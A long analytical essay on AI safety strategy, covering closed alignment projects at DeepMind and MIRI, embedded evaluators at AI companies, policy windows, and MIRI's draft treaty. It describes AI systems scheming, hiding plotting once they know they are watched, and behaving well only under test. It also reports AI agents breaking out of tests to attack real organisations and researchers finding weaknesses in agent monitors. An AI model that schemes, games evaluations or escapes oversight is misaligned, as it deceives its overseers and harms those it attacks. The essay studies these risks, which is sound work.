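He also thought that a company could not keep a secret just by not publishing it. If 150 employees know an idea and every system administrator can copy the code, some of them will talk over a beer with outsiders. Once people can see that the situation is deteriorating, someone of doubtful loyalty will take a copy. Suppose that each person with access has a 1 percent chance of leaking the secret in a given year. The chance of at least one leak over two years is about 10 percent with five people and about 95 percent with 150. The 1 percent is invented, but it is hard to choose a figure at which 150 people are anywhere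 near as safe as five. Leaks also differ in how much harm they do. A careless remark may only tell a rival which direction to try, while a stolen model saves it nearly all the work.

### Partitions inside DeepMind

Yudkowsky proposed a "need to know" rule, under which people get only the information their own work requires. He wanted DeepMind to set up an internal partition in which accomplished researchers could form smaller partitions of their own. These researchers would not publish their work or share it with the rest of DeepMind, though they might have to report to Demis Hassabis, the company's head.

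Most of the proposal was about careers. It said that researchers who found something interesting and kept it quiet should still get credit inside the company, high salaries, promotions and support for their next project. He did not think formal permission from DeepMind to keep results secret would be enough if anyone who used it looked odd and got passed over afterwards. He added that he would want all this even if a truck ran him over the next day, so he wasn't only asking for a place to work for himself.

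The partitions would have cost little, since DeepMind already had the staff and the computers. They would also have kept the researchers in practice, which the previous section found to be much of the difficulty in keeping a team ready. But a partition only controls who learns of a discovery. If five people inside it found an alignment method that worked, somebody above them, possibly one man in Yudkowsky's sketch, would still have to halt other projects, give them the company's best model and accept the delay.

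### What would make a project adequate?

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) covers the whole organisation, including its leaders. Yudkowsky drafted it in 2017, and MIRI staff released it with few changes after several failed attempts to produce a revision they were happy with. In the comments, Rob Bensinger quoted a 2017 strategy summary in which MIRI defined an "operationally adequate" project by much the same criteria.

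Such a project needs trustworthy command, because whoever controls the first aligned AGI will have enormous power. The people who would use the AGI must be committed to the common good. The project must be able to keep its discoveries inside (research closure) and stop outsiders from stealing them (operational security). In the chat, Yudkowsky named the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services as the potential thieves, so ordinary office security would not be enough. The project also needs enough resources to get far ahead of its competitors, because it will have to use much of that lead for safety work. Its staff must heavily prioritize alignment and have a security mindset. MIRI wanted developers to state every basic assumption behind their case for safety and to be able to check each one.

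As with the pandemic scores, a project that fails one of these conditions can't make up for it by doing well on the others. Excellent security, for example, would make things worse if the project's commanders were bad. MIRI wrote in 2017 that it knew of no project that met all the conditions, though it saw various ways that one could.

MIRI also listed a separate condition, that developers understand how their system solves problems well enough to account for all of its AGI-level computation. No organisation can meet this condition by hiring people and setting rules. Security engineers do something similar when they explain simply why a program has no hidden weakness. Nobody understood large neural networks this well in 2017, and MIRI doubted that developers could add such an understanding to most AGI designs afterwards without delays of several years. A technical surprise might supply it,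 and an organisation that met the other criteria could then use it.

### MIRI's own closed programme

MIRI had itself tried working in secret. In 2017, it announced that it was starting to explore new research directions alongside its older mathematical work and planned to hire about ten researchers in two years (MIRI, 2017). By December 2019, it had added eight, with a ninth due in February, and had doubled the size of its alignment team (MIRI, 2019).

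The researchers hoped to replace gradient descent, the method that trains modern neural networks by making many small corrections. They wanted an equally general way to build capable systems, designed from the start so that people could understand and align the results. They did not expect it to beat existing methods on speed or cost. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) explained that MIRI would now keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit.

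Soares's main reason was about how researchers think. An idea that makes alignment clearer might also help somebody build more powerful AI, and it can take years to find out. Researchers who expected to publish were avoiding ideas they hadn't yet checked for this danger. At closed MIRI retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, researchers reported thinking more freely. Soares also thought early ideas were hardly worth sharing. Michael Faraday wrote hundreds of pages of notes on electromagnetism, and other scientists lost little by waiting for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations.

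Soares wrote in November 2018 that nobody involved expected the research to end soon. A year later, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares judged that the project had largely failed, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. It was moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. Some staff left MIRI, some stayed to try to rescue the research, and others moved to different experiments.

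Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the cause. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, including the cost of moving staff during the pandemic, and had enough support to skip a formal fundraiser that winter. Soares did not know whether the problem was how MIRI had done the work, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind it. Outsiders were less able to tell, because they had never seen most of the research.

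### Secrecy without an idea

The programme shows that a closed group of able people can work for three years without finding an idea that its own leaders want to pursue further. But it was not a fair test of the project Yudkowsky asked for the following year. Although it had trusted staff, money and secrecy, its researchers were looking for a breakthrough rather than waiting to apply one, and they deliberately avoided the methods that the leading laboratories used.

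It also left little of the capacity he wanted. Nine months after Soares's verdict, Yudkowsky said in the chat that nobody seemed able to run large closed machine-learning projects. MIRI had hired engineers and taught them to keep secrets, but much of their code was written in Haskell, a programming language popular with theorists, for an approach MIRI was now abandoning. If somebody had found a way to align large neural networks in 2021, a team that had spent those years building such networks would have been much closer to being able to use it.

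In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Bensinger said MIRI was short of two kinds of people. By far the more important were people who could come up with promising new ideas, who seemed to be rare. MIRI also needed executives who could run a large alignment project without much help. Bensinger quoted a post about one of MIRI's projects that described a handful of Yudkowsky's ideas as worth pursuing, but each needed someone who could understand the hopeful part of the idea and lead the work without constant correction. A funder who wanted to build readiness could start with the shortage of executives, since people can learn to manage research before the right idea exists, though training them wouldn't produce the idea.

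To address the lack of ideas, Bensinger proposed that hundreds of people try hundreds of approaches, after which much of the field could move to whichever had worked best. People would need to know about one another's results, so openness helps the search for a surprise, though applying it later to a very capable system may require secrecy.

Publishing alignment ideas while withholding anything that makes AI more capable works if the two are easy to tell apart, but Soares thought it very hard to predict whether an alignment idea would also advance capabilities. It could be like interval arithmetic, his example of the kind that is safe to publish, which tracks how large the error in each answer could be and makes calculations more reliable but never faster. Or it could be like his other example, probability theory, which does not recognise pictures of cats by itself but was central to discovering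 the methods that do.

He conceded that this matters less if AGI is close. If existing methods are nearly sufficient, a new theory of alignment will have little time to inspire a different route to AGI and will mainly affect the systems people already have. Someone who expects AGI within a few years therefore has less reason to hide alignment theory than someone who expects it in thirty. Stolen models, by contrast, are most dangerous when AGI is near.

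By 2022 MIRI was publishing more of its views. Bensinger explained that it was less sure how to solve the alignment problem and thought candid discussion would help. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI reported that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer thought people should attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability. They wanted people to find ways to make human minds more capable first, and leave alignment to those more capable minds. At least one colleague disagreed with MIRI's broader turn towards public communication and wanted it to keep a substantial focus on research.

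### The costs of closure

Soares had listed many of secrecy's drawbacks in 2018, when he still expected it to speed up the work. MIRI would get less scientific feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere, and would find it harder to judge possible recruits because it could try working with fewer of them. He considered the lost feedback a real drawback, but thought outsiders would lose little, because people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why the researchers had written them.

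Those misunderstandings could also have been useful to MIRI. When readers misunderstand a paper, its idea may not be clear yet, and the purpose of MIRI's research was to make ideas clear. The evidence that working in private helped comes from the researchers who did it, who enjoyed the work and were wrong about its prospects. Nobody can say whether an outside critic would have found the problem sooner. But a closed project can bring in a few critics who promise secrecy, and the danger of leaks is a weak reason not to do even that.

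Secrecy can also lead two groups to do the same work. Soares admitted that the longer MIRI held a result back, the more likely it was that somebody else would discover it independently and the less time others would have to build on it. He replied that MIRI could still share a finding with selected groups. Duplication was also less likely than usual, because few people outside MIRI were attempting anything similar. The risk would be greater for a secret project at a large AI company, because several rivals may be working on the same problem with nearly the same methods. If two of them each spend six months rediscovering a safety technique, each loses a quarter of a two-year window.

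A more serious objection is that a closed project puts great power in a few hands. MIRI gave a partial reply in its 2017 strategy summary. It wanted the developers to build an aligned AGI with the minimum abilities needed, use it for a few concrete tasks that would end the immediate danger, and leave the larger questions about humanity's future until people had time to think. MIRI warned that anyone who rushed to impose their own idea of the best future would probably make catastrophic mistakes.

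This depends on a limited task being easier to specify safely than human values as a whole. Vanessa Kosoy, who did theoretical research for MIRI, doubted it. In the discussion of the *Six Dimensions* post, she considered the task of putting a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects, and pointed out that nearly all the complexity is hidden in the word "undesirable". She suggested that what an agent wants might be a simpler mathematical idea. Yudkowsky answered that it would be far harder to learn what people want through training at safe levels of intelligence, with human raters whom a clever system could fool. Even if he is right, the public would have to trust the project to stop after its limited task, and would have few ways to make sure that a secret project did.

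Outsiders also can't check what a closed group says about itself. Soares expected donors to have trouble telling whether MIRI's work deserved support. He had no remedy and wrote that MIRI would probably bear the full effect. This is an inconvenience for a nonprofit with a few dozen donors, but it is the central problem for a company that says its AGI is safe. By 2026, AI companies were offering to address it by letting a few outsiders in.

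### Who could do the work in late 2026?

The leading AI companies have most of what Yudkowsky wanted in 2021. They own the strongest models and have the computing power and engineers to train more. Outside researchers mostly depend on the access these companies give them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, acknowledges in its *Featured Research* that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units of text used to measure model usage. Evaluators can use tokens to run experiments on a finished model, but not to train a new one by a different method, which an alignment breakthrough might require.

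Outside groups have more money than they used to. In August 2026, METR announced it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly ten times what MIRI expected to spend in 2020. METR planned to use the money to assess risks, test monitoring systems and investigate incidents, so it was not building a team to apply an alignment method.

Access to the models has improved too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models. They also shared the models' raw chains of thought (the text a model produces as it works towards an answer) and a wide range of private information about how they used and monitored AI. In 2021, Yudkowsky was asking for any foothold inside one such company.

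Some outsiders have also worked inside the companies. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood, the group that had seemed too inexperienced in 2021, did the same at OpenAI with similar results. If one or two visitors can find weaknesses in three weeks, the visits are clearly worthwhile, but the results are less encouraging about the companies' readiness. Yudkowsky thought of security mostly as stopping people who might steal the code, but by 2026 the AI agents themselves had become a threat. In July of that year, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

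Every outside organisation with access is also another place attackers could steal from. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a small nonprofit will still struggle to defend itself against an intelligence service.

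### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company with employee-like access. Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. Less than a week later, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such arrangements credible. The signatories asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the company. They also wanted each company to use several evaluation organisations, and evaluators to be open about their methods, findings and access.

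Anthropic's first choice, Accenture, did not obviously meet these conditions. Anthropic already had a joint business group with the consulting firm and planned to pay it directly for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture may do the work well, but a firm that earns money by selling its client's products has a reason to judge them leniently.

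The agreement with METR looks stronger. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it could not make everything public, because some of the information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see much of this information and publish their conclusions. The Italian site Punto Informatico reported in *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* that six METR employees would get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, except to user data, legal matters and the architecture of the models. Anthropic could ask METR to redact information in certain predefined categories but could not forbid it to publish.

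This answers part of the objection that nobody can check a closed group's claims. Six people can examine the evidence without 150 learning the secrets, and the public gets a judgment from someone the company does not employ. It is harder to say how much the arrangement has produced so far, because METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report in the five weeks after the announcement but had already been reviewing such reports for a year.

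OpenAI moved more slowly, and a dispute over contact with outsiders came first. In October it dismissed three employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. The public can't tell who is right. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and an evaluator learns much less from staff who fear being fired for talking to her. A need-to-know rule, which Yudkowsky wanted for good reasons, can have this effect unless the company states clearly what employees may tell evaluators.

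On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, among them METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and was glad that OpenAI had acted without being forced to. But he wrote that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise because they did not give the evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as meeting a weaker commitment, the voluntary accord AI companies had signed at the White House in September. Mowshowitz hoped this first phase would lead to the fuller version.

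Yudkowsky asked for five people in a sealed-off part of Anthropic. Five years later, six outsiders have access there, but for a different job, which is to judge how dangerous the company's systems are. They are least likely to see information about how the models are built, which is what somebody applying a new alignment method would need most. If such a method appeared tomorrow, AI companies' own researchers would have to try it, on computers that their employers also want to use for the next product.

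A company could test its readiness with a drill. It could give a small team a description of a safety technique that is new to most staff, then measure how long the team takes to get permission, computing time and a copy of the company's best model, and to run a proper test. The embedded evaluators could publish the number of days without revealing anything about the technique.

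## What institutions and policy drafts could be ready before a political opening?

A company can hold a drill to learn how quickly its researchers could test a new safety technique, but governments can rehearse much less of their response, because a law or treaty also needs support from politicians, which nobody can schedule. John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied how the US government decides which problems to take up, developed a well-known account of how moments of political support arise.

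Kingdon described three streams that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, journalists, officials and campaigners draw attention to something that has gone wrong. In the policy stream, specialists develop possible solutions and argue about their cost and feasibility. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and the balance of power between politicians. Major change becomes possible when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable solution, and politicians have a reason to act, all at the same time. Kingdon called this a policy window and thought it stayed open only briefly.

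In his account, specialists often develop a solution before the problem it ends up solving arises. Others, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, spend their own time, money and reputation promoting a proposal until they can attach it to something politicians care about. If nobody has a good proposal when the window opens, politicians who want to act may adopt a bad one.

Kingdon's theory is better at explaining past decisions than at predicting new ones. Once a law has passed, a historian can nearly always find a window, but the theory can't be used to predict when the next one will open.

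### Securing the Soviet arsenal

In the autumn of 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory. American officials feared that some of them would reach terrorists or hostile states. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, proposed that the United States help pay to secure and dismantle the weapons.

Congress acted quickly. On 19 November, the House of Representatives passed a bill, introduced that same day, to give tanks and other armoured vehicles to NATO allies. The Senate added the proposed Soviet programme on 25 November, and the House agreed two days later. President George H. W. Bush signed the law on 12 December, 23 days after the bill was introduced and two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

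A failed coup in Moscow that August had shown that the problem was real. But earlier in November, Nunn and a colleague in the House had dropped a plan to spend up to $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union, because other members feared voters' reaction. Meanwhile, a Harvard group that included Ashton Carter, a physicist and later secretary of defence, had written *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of what could happen to the Soviet arsenal if the country fell apart. Carter briefed senators on it only days before the vote.

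The study seems to have helped, since it let Nunn and Lugar present the money as protection for Americans instead of foreign aid. But it was at most a few months old, and Nunn had been trying to pass something similar without it. The expertise behind the study was older. Carter and one of his co-authors had helped edit a large book on the control of nuclear weapons in 1987, when hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to collapse. They could write quickly about an event they hadn't foreseen because they already understood most of the subject.

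Passing the law also took less time than carrying it out. The United States and Russia did not sign the agreement that released the money until June 1992, six months later. American officials did not remove about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from a poorly secured warehouse in Kazakhstan until 1994. An earlier understanding with the Russians might have saved months, while a better draft of the law in 1991 would have saved days.

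### What surprised MIRI in 2023

In 2021 Yudkowsky had little interest in preparing for a political opening. He worried that public fear would block any project able to use a technical miracle, and he distrusted the thinking behind a campaign to stir up that fear. In the transcript MIRI published, he compares the idea to the bad argument that something must be done, this is something, and therefore this must be done. He couldn't see how the campaign would lead to victory, and thought this made it hard to work out the details. He also expected the fear to produce a government AGI project, which he thought would be harder to improve than DeepMind.

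Kingdon's account supports part of this. Alarm opens a policy window but doesn't determine which proposal passes. That is a good reason to write the proposal before raising the alarm, but a weaker reason to stay out of politics.

When MIRI announced its turn towards policy in January 2024, its first objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understood such systems far better. Public communication was meant to support that objective.

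The first of MIRI's several reasons was bad news. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, so dangerous AI now seemed to need few or no further breakthroughs. The good news was that people outside the field had listened. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, had warned the public about the danger. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a Senate forum on AI, the majority leader opened it by asking guests how likely they thought doomsday was. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

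This was a modest positive model violation. MIRI had treated public and political indifference as more or less fixed, and the evidence showed that this was too pessimistic. But a senator who asks about doomsday hasn't necessarily agreed to act. MIRI still thought policy very unlikely to save anyone, and preferred it because every other plan looked worse. Some of its relative optimism about treaties came from losing hope in alignment research.

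MIRI also suggested that governments not yet willing to stop AI development could build an "off switch" and decide later whether to use it. This would consist of the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field. MIRI thought this groundwork could become important if a major but survivable AI disaster alarmed politicians, which is the kind of window Kingdon described.

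But MIRI wasn't ready for the opening it had noticed. Yudkowsky outlined a moratorium in *Time* in March 2023, and MIRI published a full draft agreement 32 months later, in November 2025. If a president had wanted a treaty in 2024, MIRI could have offered only an outline. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that members of both houses of Congress had been asking which laws would help, and admits that it was not written by policy experts.

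### A draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full draft. Superintelligence here means AI that is substantially smarter than people at every kind of thinking. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building it, possibly for decades. They would be the first two members of an executive council that oversees a technical body, and either could veto that body's decisions.

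The main limits are on the amount of computation developers use to train a model, which they measure in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only methods on an official list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

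The upper limit is low enough that the agreement would have banned a model that already existed in 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The agreement limits computation instead because developers can estimate it in advance.

To enforce the limits, governments need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities or have it monitored in place. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. Cheating with one cluster of that size would therefore be very slow, since reaching the upper limit of 10^24 would take about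 two years.

This hundredfold margin would shrink as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a small unmonitored cluster could match today's 10^24 FLOP models with a week of training. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to catch up with existing models might instead fall by a factor of 60 a year, in which case the margin would last less than 14 months.

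The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general AI systems, more efficient AI chips, and methods for spreading a training run over many unmonitored places. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to keep track of. They cite as one precedent a centre that grew out of the Nunn-Lugar programme and gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

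Under the draft, a country that suspected cheating could request an inspection, and the suspected country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the executive council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block any inspection of its own territory. The two countries would still have their intelligence services, which the draft relies on heavily. It would be hard to get both to sign a rule that neither could block, but this rule is weakest when one of them is suspected of cheating, which is when inspections matter most.

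As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions". After sanctions and other pressure, a member could sabotage another country's AI project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even if that country never joined. The other members promise not to retaliate. Before leaving, a member must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the 2025 airstrikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents. Neither country had nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb data centres in a country that has them would be less credible because it would be much more dangerous to carry out. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge in the draft that sanctions failed to stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

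### A halt and a technical breakthrough

The draft treaty from Yudkowsky's institute would outlaw the project he wanted in 2021. A closed team that tried a new training method on a leading model would exceed the upper limit, and even a medium-sized run could not use a method missing from the official list. The technical body could add the method or grant an exception, but the United States or China could refuse. Yudkowsky's earlier worry that political success might block a technical miracle therefore applies to this treaty.

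How much this delay matters depends on how well the halt works. If it lasts for decades, a researcher with a promising alignment method can spend a year getting permission to test it. If the agreement is collapsing and several countries are about to resume training, a year could be all the time left. MIRI could reduce the problem by drafting a procedure now for testing alignment methods under the agreement, with deadlines for the two governments to reply.

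Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of success lasting several years, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a cautious, internationally monitored project exists to build it. That requires people to do the research during the delay. Soares and Yudkowsky favoured an alternative, copying human minds into computers. One reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy similarly argued that researchers should build up that field before a pause starts if the pause is likely to be short or fragile. Another reader thought the technology was many decades away, in which case a short pause would not give researchers enough time to develop it.

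### Promises with a trigger

Many people who worry about AI don't want to stop it yet. Some of them, including Karnofsky, favour if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have specified protections in place if a system shows a particular dangerous ability, and to delay the system if they aren't ready. For example, if tests show that a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, the developer might have to keep the model from the public until the developer can block such requests and protect the model from theft.

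People can agree on an if-then commitment even if they disagree about when AI will gain the ability that triggers it. Someone who thinks the ability is 20 years away gives up almost nothing by signing, and someone who expects it next year gets some protection. Political support is therefore easier to find for an if-then commitment than for a halt. But most of the sacrifice comes later, when the system exists and the company wants to sell it, and a company that wrote its own commitment can then rewrite it. A law would be harder to change, but passing one requires its own policy window.

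Scher and colleagues think that waiting for a trigger is too risky. If developers can't predict when a dangerous ability will appear, they may discover it only after training the model. Governments would then have to control every use of that model as well as the training of new ones, which would require more intrusive monitoring. By then, AI chips would also have spread to more places, and some countries might have built secret facilities.

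Like if-then commitments, MIRI's draft is a set of rules with triggers, but its triggers are amounts of computation, which a developer knows before training starts. Computation is a crude measure of danger, so the draft would ban many harmless models. Tests of ability are more precise if the system doesn't hide what it can do. If dangerous abilities appear gradually and tests detect them, if-then commitments will be far less burdensome than a halt. But if a misaligned system can behave well until it has power, as Karnofsky fears it might, the tests may never trigger the commitments.

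### The case against a halt

Scher and colleagues list several downsides of their proposal. The world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry would bear large costs. These losses are easiest to accept for someone who already thinks the risk is high. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to justify an agreement, but a government also needs to know how far the agreement would lower that chance. The case for a halt would be much weaker if cheating meant that the chance fell only from 10 percent to 9, rather than to 2.

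Cheating is a serious possibility. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. According to the draft, a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and intelligence services could easily miss such a project. Countries outside the agreement are another difficulty. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without policing anyone else, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. But two years is as long as the lead Yudkowsky hoped for in 2021, so even an imperfect agreement could help people who were ready to use the time.

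Another objection is that the remedy could itself be harmful. Governments that track chips, monitor training and keep lists of researchers could use the same powers against their critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This reply is convincing only if superintelligence is coming, since otherwise people would be accepting new surveillance to prevent something that was not going to happen.

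Other critics share MIRI's fears but would prefer AI to improve slowly and steadily, and worry that a 30-year halt would end in a sudden rush. A defender of the treaty answered that a world able to choose when to restart could also choose to restart slowly. That is fair if the coalition is still in control when the halt ends, but if the halt ends because the coalition has broken up, a rush might well follow.

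One reader of MIRI's 2024 announcement expected the new strategy to fail politically while discouraging people from doing technical research. If so, MIRI would have made a good technical surprise less likely without gaining anything politically. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happened.

### Drafts and decisions in 2026

The events of 2026 tested whether prepared texts get used, and several were available by the summer. In June, OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation of the most capable AI systems. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the plan came out the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and alongside a draft bill from members of both parties, the Great American AI Act. MIRI's text had also become easier to use. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condensed more than 50 pages into an informal post in May, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues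 (2026) published a 16-page version in conference proceedings in July.

Then, over the summer, AI agents broke out of their tests and attacked real organisations. In Kingdon's terms, these incidents supplied the problem. Part of the industry then called for a slower pace, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and in Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". By the end of September, AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and the United States and China had agreed to talk.

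*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the new dialogue to meet by November. The agreement also created a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the following week would take the dialogue further. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) described what he expected from it. His expectations can be compared with the steps that Scher and colleagues imagined on the way to their full agreement.

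| Step in MIRI's staged plan | What Bessent described |
|---|---|
| Secure channels between senior officials | A direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents |
| Yearly confidential reports on each side's most consequential AI systems | An exchange of good practice in testing models before release |
| Advance notice of very large training runs | No equivalent |
| Limits on training, with verification | No equivalent |

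The first step matches well, since Scher and colleagues had also recommended that the two governments set up AI hotlines immediately. Officials may not have got the idea from MIRI, though. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and anyone worried about a dangerous misunderstanding between two powers might think of copying it. The second match is much looser, because a country can explain how it tests its models without revealing what they can do.

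Governments and companies chose the easiest measures available and did not adopt the binding limits in MIRI's draft. They had proposals but lacked political will. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. His remark partly supports Yudkowsky's worry about officials who want their own country to get there first, but Trump also agreed to the alert channel.

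This is weak evidence about the value of MIRI's draft treaty, which was written for far more alarmed leaders, but it is better evidence about what else to prepare. MIRI has written that it has much more to say about ambitious proposals than about laws that would be easier to pass but less useful. The 2026 opening allowed only the easier kind. A group preparing for the next one could draft several texts that require different amounts of political will, such as rules for the alert channel, a law requiring companies to report incidents, and an agreement to announce large training runs in advance.

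Some preparation also takes so long that it must begin before a window opens. Lawyers can draft a bill in weeks, but the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to build tamper-resistant chips that reveal how their owners are using them, although cruder versions might be ready in months. They think engineers could adapt existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Without that technology, inspectors would need regular physical access to data centres, which China and the United States may be unwilling to allow. A register of chips would be useful for a halt, export controls or an if-then law, and governments could start compiling one before they agree on any of these policies.

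## What technical good news has come since 2021, and was it real?

Apart from the political interest that surprised MIRI in 2023, three developments might count as the good news Yudkowsky hoped for. Language models learned to understand what people want from them, many came to reason in text that people can read, and by 2026 they were doing some alignment research. But Yudkowsky had also predicted that people would celebrate good news that wasn't real.

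In September 2021 Yudkowsky described how this might happen. An AI system begins to plot openly against its operators because it hasn't yet understood that they are watching. As it gets better at predicting them, it works out that they will react badly, and the visible plotting stops. This ought to alarm the operators, but Yudkowsky expected them to say, "Oh, yay, it stopped plotting", and to credit their latest round of training.

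### How to recognise false good news

A good test result is evidence that a system is safe only if an unsafe system would probably have done worse. Suppose a developer gives a new system a 5 percent chance of being sound, meaning that it would behave well even if nobody could stop it. A sound system passes her test 95 percent of the time. If an unsound system passes with probability q, Bayes' theorem gives

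P(sound after a pass) = (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × q)

If unsound systems pass 70 percent of the time, a pass raises her estimate from 5 percent to only 6.7 percent. If they pass 5 percent of the time, a pass raises her estimate to 50 percent. She sees the same result in both cases, so she has to find out separately how often unsound systems pass. One way is to build some on purpose, which is one use for the deliberately deceptive models on Karnofsky's list of projects.

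Repeating a weak test may not help much. Ten passes on the first version of the test would raise her estimate to about 53 percent if the passes were independent. But if an unsound system can pass all ten with the same trick, ten passes provide about as much evidence as one.

A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research examined scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against scheming before they acted. OpenAI reported that, across a range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise tests, complicated the study because a model that recognises a test could behave well only until it is over.

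The models often noted in their reasoning that they were in a test, and the researchers showed that this recognition made them scheme less, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Some of the thirtyfold fall may therefore have happened only because the models thought someone was checking. OpenAI acknowledged this, and also that rare but serious failures remained. The study covered two models older than GPT-5 in artificial situations, so we can't tell from it how much of the fall would carry over to ordinary use.

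Even occasional recognition can spoil a test. Unsound systems pass the better version of the developer's test only 5 percent of the time when they don't recognise it. If an unsound system recognises the test one time in five, and always behaves well when it does, it will pass 24 percent of the time. A pass then raises her estimate to 17 percent instead of 50. If it recognises the test a little over two-thirds of the time, the better test becomes as weak as the other one.

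Outside assessors now test models for evaluation awareness and scheming. Apollo Research tested Meta's Muse Spark for evaluation awareness in May 2026, according to its *Scheming research*. Two months later it found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Such a finding can show that models aren't getting worse, but it is less reassuring to someone who thinks the earlier models were unsound too.

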